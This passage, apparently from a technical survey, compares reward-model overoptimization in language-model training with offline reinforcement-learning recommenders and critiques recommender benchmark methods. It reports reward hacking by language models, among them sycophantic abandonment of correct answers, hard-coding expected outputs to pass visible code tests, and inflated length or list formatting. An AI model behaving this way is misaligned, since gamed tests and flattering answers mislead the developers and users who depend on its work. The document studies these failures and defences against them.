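The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold rewards throughout.

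They optimized against the proxy with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much as a recommender picks the item with the highest prediction. The reinforcement learning used PPO and, in most experiments, no KL penalty. The proxy reward rose under both methods, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

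Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the initial one. The gold reward, measured from its starting value, closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

with separate values of α and β for each method. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n it is at d = α/(2β), and for reinforcement learning it is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd.

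With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. It returns to its starting value at a divergence of about 148. If β were 0.3, the peak would be 3.1 at a divergence of about 106. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that β fell steadily as the proxy grew, while in reinforcement learning a single α fitted proxies of every size.

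They chose these formulas by trying several rather than deriving them, and the second cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they settled on using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The language model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both. The amount of data used to train the proxy mattered more than policy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and more data brought higher gold rewards and less overoptimization.

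KL divergence measures the amount of optimization well only within one method. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward. A recommender study that plotted real return against KL divergence would have the same problem when comparing algorithms.

The gold reward is still a model's output. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that people may also choose responses that only appear to be what they want, a source of error their experiments leave out. Recommendation test environments have a similar gap between a watch ratio or click and what the user values.

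### Why the gold reward falls

Random error alone would not necessarily make the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed and Z with a mean of zero. A response whose proxy reward is g above average then has an expected gold reward of

g × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

above average. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy is real. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it makes the proxy too optimistic, but the gold reward keeps rising as the proxy does.

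Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

Recommenders can show the same decline without any extrapolation. In the earlier catalogue of 1,010 items, the errors were larger for the poorer items, so the noise was not independent of the true reward. Choosing the item with the highest prediction then lowered the real reward from 0.60 to 0.40. Recommender logs normally have this kind of uneven coverage.

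### How much the data can support

Some methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also describes these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Correcting for response length did not eliminate overoptimization. Overoptimization can therefore occur without a separate reward model, just as recommenders that learn directly from the log still inherit its exposure bias.

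Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a given number of comparisons allows optimization to go. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of responses suit any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that no policy can gain more than

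σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part of the bound that depends on M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. About 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The expression has the same form as the earlier bound on the optimizer's curse, σ√(2 log n), but it limits the benefit rather than the disappointment, and σ is now the spread of true rewards rather than the size of the prediction errors.

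With p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the largest possible gain is about 3.6σ, and increasing the KL divergence beyond 6.4 cannot raise it. Ten times as much data raises the limit only to 4.2σ.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward did grow roughly as √log M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation, against 80.3 percent for √M. Because log M fitted almost as well (99.0 percent), the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula. The theory also predicts that the gain levels off when K is too large, but it does not explain why the gold reward falls.

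The result does not carry over directly to recommenders, because Aouad and colleagues assume that whoever selects the pairs for comparison has no information about their rewards, which is not true of a logging policy.

### KL penalties

In most of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments with a KL penalty, the penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but the gold reward at a given divergence was no higher. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

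The three clips from the section on pessimism show what such a penalty would do in a recommender. The dance, cooking and football clips had predicted rewards of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95 and true rewards of 0.70, 0.78 and 0.50. With the logging policy as the reference, the best policy under the penalty shows each clip in proportion to

logged share × exp(predicted reward / τ)

| τ | Dance | Cooking | Football | Predicted reward | Real reward |
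|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.743 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 57% | 40% | 2% | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 45% | 4% | 0.755 | 0.728 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 55% | 13% | 0.788 | 0.718 |
| 0.03 | 1% | 11% | 88% | 0.931 | 0.533 |

As the KL penalty weakens, the predicted reward keeps rising while the real reward rises slightly and then falls, as in the language-model experiments. No value of τ gives a real reward above 0.73, although always showing the cooking clip would give 0.78. The penalty depends on how often the logging policy showed a clip, not on how uncertain the clip's predicted reward is. It therefore cannot favor the cooking clip without also favoring the football clip, but MOPO's uncertainty penalty could. A strong KL penalty would also preserve the logging policy's preference for popular items.

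This example has only three items and one round, but a larger KL penalty also had little effect in the earlier comparison from *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, which cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They link the two fields themselves, citing MOPO as one source of the variance penalty.

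Suppose five reward models score two responses as follows.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rewards | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 4.0 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Lowest | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The mean ranks response B higher because one model scores it far too high. The other two rules rank response A higher. Both use the models' disagreement about the reward itself, which the penalty in the KuaiRec experiments does not include.

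Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some experiments, reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without lowering the gold reward. A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times as large to remove overoptimization, and it lowered the final gold reward considerably.

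They also tracked the variance among the five reward models during PPO training. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized their mean reward, but only about 20 percent with the variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy evidently moved toward responses that some of the models overrated, and the penalty prevented most of that movement.

### Errors that every reward model shares

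Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models of each size and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but after a policy was trained against one of them, their ratings of its responses differed much more, especially between reward models built from different pretrained models. Accuracy on held-out data is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will behave under optimization, and user models have the same problem.

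Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked best. When single reward models chose the best of many summaries, the chosen summary beat the unoptimized language model's summary 85.3 percent of the time on average. This rose to 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 percent for one with separate pretraining. An ensemble of DeepFM user models resembles the one with shared pretraining, since its members learn from the same log and differ only in their random seeds.

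Even the stronger ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In one set of human comparisons, about 8 percent of the responses were formatted as lists, but after training on the ensemble's reward, about half of the assistant's answers were. On another task, summaries doubled in length. On a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and dropped numbers.

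Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data. Similarly, user models that all lack the recent history share an error.

A second drawback is that ensembles of large reward models need extra memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes less demanding versions, such as several output layers on one shared network. Sharing more of the network saves computation, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that it would also make shared errors more likely.

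According to Aouad and colleagues, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the training comparisons cover the relevant responses well enough. Offline recommenders need a similar coverage condition. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the uncertainty sets behind pessimistic estimates account for error from having too few comparisons, but not for error from features the pretrained model never learned to represent.

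### Auditing the reward

A remedy from February 2026 searches for shared errors instead of waiting for disagreement to reveal them. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, first train a language model called the Hacker to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A second network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker also earns more for fooling the Auditor, so each has to keep up with the other. The trained Auditor then adjusts the reward for ordinary training:

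adjusted reward = r × A^γ

where γ sets how severe the adjustment is. With γ = 1, a suspicious response with a reward of 4 and A = 0.1 gets 0.4, while an ordinary one with a reward of 2 and A = 0.9 gets 1.8. The formula needs positive rewards to work this way. A reward of −2 would rise to −0.2, and a reward model fitted to comparisons has no natural zero.

The table gives results for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible code tests by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected output.

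| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Mean of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

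Auditing reduced both kinds of exploitation the most and kept nearly all of PPO's gain in helpfulness. The retrained reward model learned from the same Hacker, so its weaker results suggest that the extra training data does not fully explain the Auditor's benefit. The ensemble averaged its scores, so these results do not cover Coste and colleagues' more cautious rules. Gaming remained almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

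The Auditor learns what a good response looks like from preferred responses that Beigi and colleagues checked against a separate measure of quality for each task. A Hacker could also be trained to look for items that a recommender's user model overrates, but checking those items would require feedback from the users concerned, which the log is least likely to contain.

Developers can avoid a learned reward where a rule can check the answer. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, describes rule-based rewards as simpler and usually more stable, but tied to particular tasks. The match reward for language-model recommenders is one example.

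### Where recommendation differs

The differences below follow from the structure of the two problems, not from studies that compare them.

Liu, Shi and Sun note that many methods treat prompts as independent. Each response then gets one reward, and the telescoping lemma reduces to a single reward error. In recommendation, satiation and early exits make the reward depend on the history, whereas the gold reward model gives a response the same score however many similar responses came before it. Long conversations and multi-step tasks make language models more like recommenders in this respect, but the experiments described here do not cover them.

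Item popularity has no exact counterpart in text. A platform can show the same video to millions of people, so an error in that video's score affects all of them, whereas a language model writes a new response to each prompt. The nearest equivalent is a feature that suits almost any response, such as length or a list format. The spread of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment resembles the effect of the item mean, since both policies learned something that raised their reward nearly everywhere. But pessimism favors popular items because frequent display makes their estimates more certain, and a list format does not gain certainty in this way.

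The recommender's logging policy also introduces bias, because the log contains no user feedback on items the platform didn't show. By contrast, in a typical comparison of language model responses, the judge reads both the one she prefers and the one she rejects.

Language-model developers can also check their policy's new behavior more easily. They can show its latest responses to paid judges, refit the reward model and continue training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k such rounds would raise the final gold reward by βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up. With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, two rounds instead of one would add about 1.2. A recommender platform has to show a particular user a clip to learn her response, because a paid judge cannot tell whether she will enjoy it after the four she has just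 watched.

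## What the benchmark results can and cannot show

Unlike the language-model studies, the recommender studies mostly report only each method's reward in the test environment. A higher reward may mean that a method is less exposed to the user model's errors, but it can also come from the exit rule, the tuning or how the researchers averaged their results.

### How much the exit rule decides

Gao and colleagues wrote the exit rule by hand rather than fitting it to data on when people actually left. Every simulated user tolerates the same amount of repetition, although the CIRS user model estimated a different sensitivity for each user.

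A policy can score well under this rule without using any information about users' tastes. Suppose every video has one of KuaiRec's 31 tags and earns a reward of 0.77. If a policy picks tags at random, its interactions last about 9 rounds on average before it repeats one of the last four tags, for a total reward of 7. A policy that rotates through any five tags lasts all 30 rounds and earns 23, which is higher than DORL's published 20.5.

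The effect of length in the published results is the number of extra rounds multiplied by the old reward per round. Adding the change in reward per round multiplied by the new length gives roughly the whole gain.

| Comparison | Dataset | Gain from length | Gain from reward per round | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORL over MBPO | KuaiRec | 8.5 | −0.1 | 8.5 |
| DORL over MOPO | KuaiRec | 12.4 | −3.3 | 9.1 |
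| DORL over MBPO | KuaiRand | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| ROLeR over DORL | KuaiRec | 0.2 | 12.5 | 12.8 |

All of DORL's gain over MBPO comes from longer interactions, so it depends entirely on the exit rule. Under this rule, a method that recommends more varied categories will almost automatically have longer interactions. ROLeR's gain over DORL on KuaiRec comes almost entirely from higher reward per round, so it depends much less on the rule.

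The DORL comparison lacks a simple baseline, a greedy recommender that skips any video sharing a tag with the last four. This baseline would need no reinforcement learning and would reach the round limit as long as suitable videos remained. To match DORL's total over 30 rounds, it would have to average 0.68 per round. The ε-greedy baseline averaged 0.83 without the filter, though avoiding recent tags would mean recommending some lower-rated videos.

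### Other exit settings

Gao and colleagues also tested DORL with different values of N, the number of recent videos that the rule checks. Other model-based methods could earn more than DORL when N was 1, but DORL earned more than every other method when N was above 3. They describe this as evidence of robustness, but the ranking depended on their choice of N.

The reversal makes sense. With N = 1, a policy only has to avoid showing the same category twice in a row, so alternating between two categories is enough, whereas with N = 4 it needs at least five. If most policies manage to alternate when N = 1, the reward per round decides the ranking, and DORL gives up some of that reward for variety. Gao and colleagues do not say whether they retuned the penalty weights for each N. If they kept the weights chosen for N = 4, DORL was at a disadvantage when N was 1.

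The papers also define the exit rule differently. In the main DORL test, an interaction ends when more than M of the last N videos share a category with the new one, and M is 0. For the test with varying N, the paper gives M as 10, which is presumably a misprint, because the rule could then never end an interaction when N is 10 or less. The ROLeR and DARLR papers describe an exit after M items of the same category, again with M = 0, which taken literally would end every interaction immediately.

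The results for CIRS vary between studies too. The CIRS paper found that CIRS lost its advantage over simpler baselines once the window reached four videos. In the ROLeR paper, CIRS converged to the 30-round limit with a four-video window, as did DORL and ROLeR.

### The exit rule during training

Gao and colleagues state that the test environments were unavailable during training. They do not say whether the simulated interactions ended under the same exit rule, and the meaning of the length results depends heavily on whether they did.

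Indirect evidence suggests that the simulations in this line of work did use such a rule. Without one, a plain policy would have had no reason to vary its recommendations. Yet CIRS without its satiation term learned to reach a 100-round limit, and plain A2C lasted 29.9 rounds on KuaiRec in the EasyRL4Rec comparison.

If the DORL simulations used the test's exit rule, the model-based policies could learn it by trial and error over many thousands of interactions. The model-free methods had no such practice, because for them Gao and colleagues used the rule only to cut the logs into separate sequences. This difference may explain part of the model-based methods' large advantage.

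A real platform has no written exit rule to copy into its simulator, so it would have to estimate from its logs when people leave. A policy trained on a wrong estimate could perform badly. For example, a policy trained with N = 1 might alternate between dance and cooking clips for 30 rounds, but in a test with N = 4, the third clip would end the interaction. Researchers could measure this risk by training policies under one exit rule and testing them under another.

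### Tuning in the test environment

Gao and colleagues ran a grid search over DORL's two penalty weights in each test environment, trying 11 values of each weight, or 121 combinations. The best entropy weight was 100 times as large on KuaiRec as on KuaiRand, and a platform with only logged data would have had little basis for choosing between those two values.

Choosing the best of many test results also reintroduces the optimizer's curse. Suppose all settings are equally good and repeated training runs differ with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of 121 results for DORL would then be about 1.3 too high on average. For MOPO, which has one penalty weight, the best of 11 results would be about 0.8 too high. The 0.5 gap between these two errors is more than half of DORL's lead over MOPO on KuaiRand (0.9), but only a small fraction of its lead on KuaiRec (9.1).

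The tuning ranges in the DARLR paper allow far more combinations. There are 1,600 for each dataset from the number of reference users, the two weights in the selector's reward and the two penalty weights, before any choices about the state trackers. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many they tried. DARLR led ROLeR by 2.0 on KuaiRec and 0.4 on KuaiRand, and choosing the best-scoring combination could account for a good part of that lead.

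ROLeR's lead over DORL is harder to explain this way. Its cumulative reward usually changed by less than 2 across a wide range of neighbor counts, and ROLeR beat DORL on all four datasets at every count tested.

Zhang and colleagues considered entropy weights of at most 1 for DARLR, a fifth of DORL's weight on KuaiRec, yet DARLR's interactions there lasted slightly longer than DORL's. Long interactions evidently do not require a very large entropy weight, at least with DARLR's rewards and state tracker.

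Researchers could easily separate tuning from testing on KuaiRec by choosing the weights on half of the 1,411 test users and reporting results on the other half. This would reduce the effect of selection, though both halves would still share the same exit rule.

### What the average over 200 passes hides

Because the main tables average over all 200 passes, a method that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same level later. Suppose two policies each last 5 rounds at first and 30 rounds after learning to avoid the exit. If one learns this after 26 passes and the other after 115, their average lengths are 26.8 and 15.6, almost exactly the published figures for DORL and MBPO, even though the two example policies end up equally good.

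The curves in the ROLeR paper show that this is not the full explanation. On KuaiRec, MBPO was in a group that stayed below the methods that converged to 30 rounds. But early learning affects the averages, and after its first pass ROLeR already lasted about 20 rounds.

An average can also hide a decline. A policy whose reward rises to 25 and then falls to 15 can have the same average as one that stays at 20. Overoptimization would produce the first pattern, and a platform would want to stop training at the peak.

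The ± figures in these tables appear to measure how much the results changed over the 200 passes, including the improvement from learning. They do not show how much a second training run would differ from the first, which a reader needs to know to judge a small lead. The ROLeR paper gives the same average for ROLeR on KuaiRec in two tables, but the standard deviation is 2.6403 in one and 2.6337 in the other. The ratio is 1.0025, which is what results from applying the two usual formulas for standard deviation to the same 200 values. Other pairs in the paper have the same ratio.

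Repeated runs would be practical. Zhang and colleagues report that each ROLeR experiment took less than three hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, ten runs each of MBPO, MOPO, DORL and ROLeR would take at most 120 hours.

### Reused baselines and repeated experiments

The baseline figures in the ROLeR paper match those in the DORL paper to every digit DORL prints. The DARLR paper repeats them and adds ROLeR's published figures. Neither later paper says whether it reran the methods, but separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely. The 12.0 reported for MBPO in all three papers therefore probably comes from a single set of results.

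Reusing earlier results also carries over differences in setup. DARLR uses an attention-based state tracker, but its table lists DORL's result with an averaging tracker. DARLR's lead on KuaiRec would be 10.8 instead of 14.7 if the table used the 24.4 that DORL reached with an attention tracker and random item embeddings.

The ROLeR study, by a separate research group, partially reproduced DORL by running a modified version. The DORL scores from that study and from the EasyRL4Rec team were all somewhat above the published 20.5, so DORL's performance seems fairly reproducible. DORL's lead over unpenalized training is much less certain, because plain A2C did better than DORL in the EasyRL4Rec comparison, though with only one random seed.

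The DORL, ROLeR and DARLR papers report results only from test environments. Virtual Taobao's test on real customers evaluated a limit on actions, not an uncertainty penalty.

### Filled-in feedback on KuaiRand

According to the ROLeR paper, its KuaiRand test and the one in the DORL paper used the same DeepFM reward model, fitted to the randomly exposed videos. Those videos provide only about 43 recorded responses per user. The user model used to train the policy is also a DeepFM, but it is fitted to the ordinary log.

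The two models learn from different responses, so they should not share errors caused by chance or by the logging policy's choices. The test can expose a policy that exploits those errors. But the models can share errors caused by their common design or by having little data on each user.

Suppose 10 percent of users are fans of a clip and would click on it with probability 0.9, while everyone else would click with probability 0.2. If neither model can identify the fans, both predict the average, 0.27, for everyone. A policy that shows the clip to a non-fan then scores 0.27 in the test instead of 0.20. A better method that finds the fans also scores 0.27, instead of 0.90. The test would therefore hide both the first policy's error and the better method's improvement.

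Researchers could check for this by counting only recommendations with a recorded response, as Huang and colleagues did in one of their tests. If 0.6 percent of user-video pairs have a recorded response, and the policy is no more likely to choose those pairs than others, 100 interactions of 30 rounds would contain about 17 recorded responses. A reliable check would need many more interactions and a policy that recommends a wide range of videos.

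### Next-item prediction and simulated users

The interactive tests do avoid two problems with next-item prediction, the usual test, which checks whether a recommender ranks a user's next logged item highly. If a user watched a football clip next, recommending a cooking clip counts as a mistake even if she would have enjoyed it more. The test also doesn't measure how a recommendation affects later rounds.

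In *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2023) argue that next-item prediction is unsuitable for evaluating recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, because it cannot reflect the benefits that reinforcement learning is supposed to bring and it hides critical deficiencies in some offline agents. Gao and colleagues cite this paper to explain why they measure reward over whole interactions. The criticism applies more directly to the language-model recommenders discussed earlier, because their hit rates and NDCG scores come from next-item prediction.

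A later paper, *On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation*, calls it counterintuitive that reinforcement learning often beats ordinary training on a one-shot test of next-item accuracy, since that test does not measure long-term reward. A good score on the test therefore needs an explanation other than better planning.

Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2022) argued in *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* that simulation is preferable to offline metrics. A simulator can generate outcomes for recommendations that are not in the log, but those outcomes depend on how its designers make the simulated users behave. KuaiRec combines real responses to individual videos with an invented rule for when users leave, so its reward per round is more trustworthy than its interaction length.

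### Measuring exploitation directly

With KuaiRec, researchers could plot the simulated and real return of one policy throughout training. After each pass, they would run the policy against the user model and in the test environment, with the same users and exit rule in both. The simulated return should use the user model's original predictions, without any penalty or entropy bonus, because those terms change the reward even when the predictions are correct.

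In a hypothetical run in which every interaction lasts 30 rounds, the results might look like this.

| Training pass | Simulated return | Real return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 19 | 2 |
| 60 | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| 100 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| 200 | 30 | 19 | 11 |

Up to pass 60, most of the simulated gain is real. Between passes 60 and 100, the policy gains 2 in simulation and nothing in the test. After pass 100, training makes the policy worse while its simulated return keeps rising.

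The gap can grow without exploitation if interactions are also getting longer. A user model that overrates every video by 0.1 produces a gap of 1 over 10 rounds and 3 over 30, even if the policy always chooses the best videos. Researchers should therefore also plot the gap per round and compare it with the average error for randomly chosen videos. If the policy is exploiting the model, predictions for the videos it recommends will become more inflated than those for the rest of the catalogue.

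The same plot for MBPO and MOPO would show why the uncertainty penalty raised the reward per round on KuaiRec. If the penalty prevents exploitation, MOPO's gap per round should grow more slowly than MBPO's. If the two gaps are equal, MOPO's higher reward must come from recommending videos that the user model also rated higher, such as those in popular categories.
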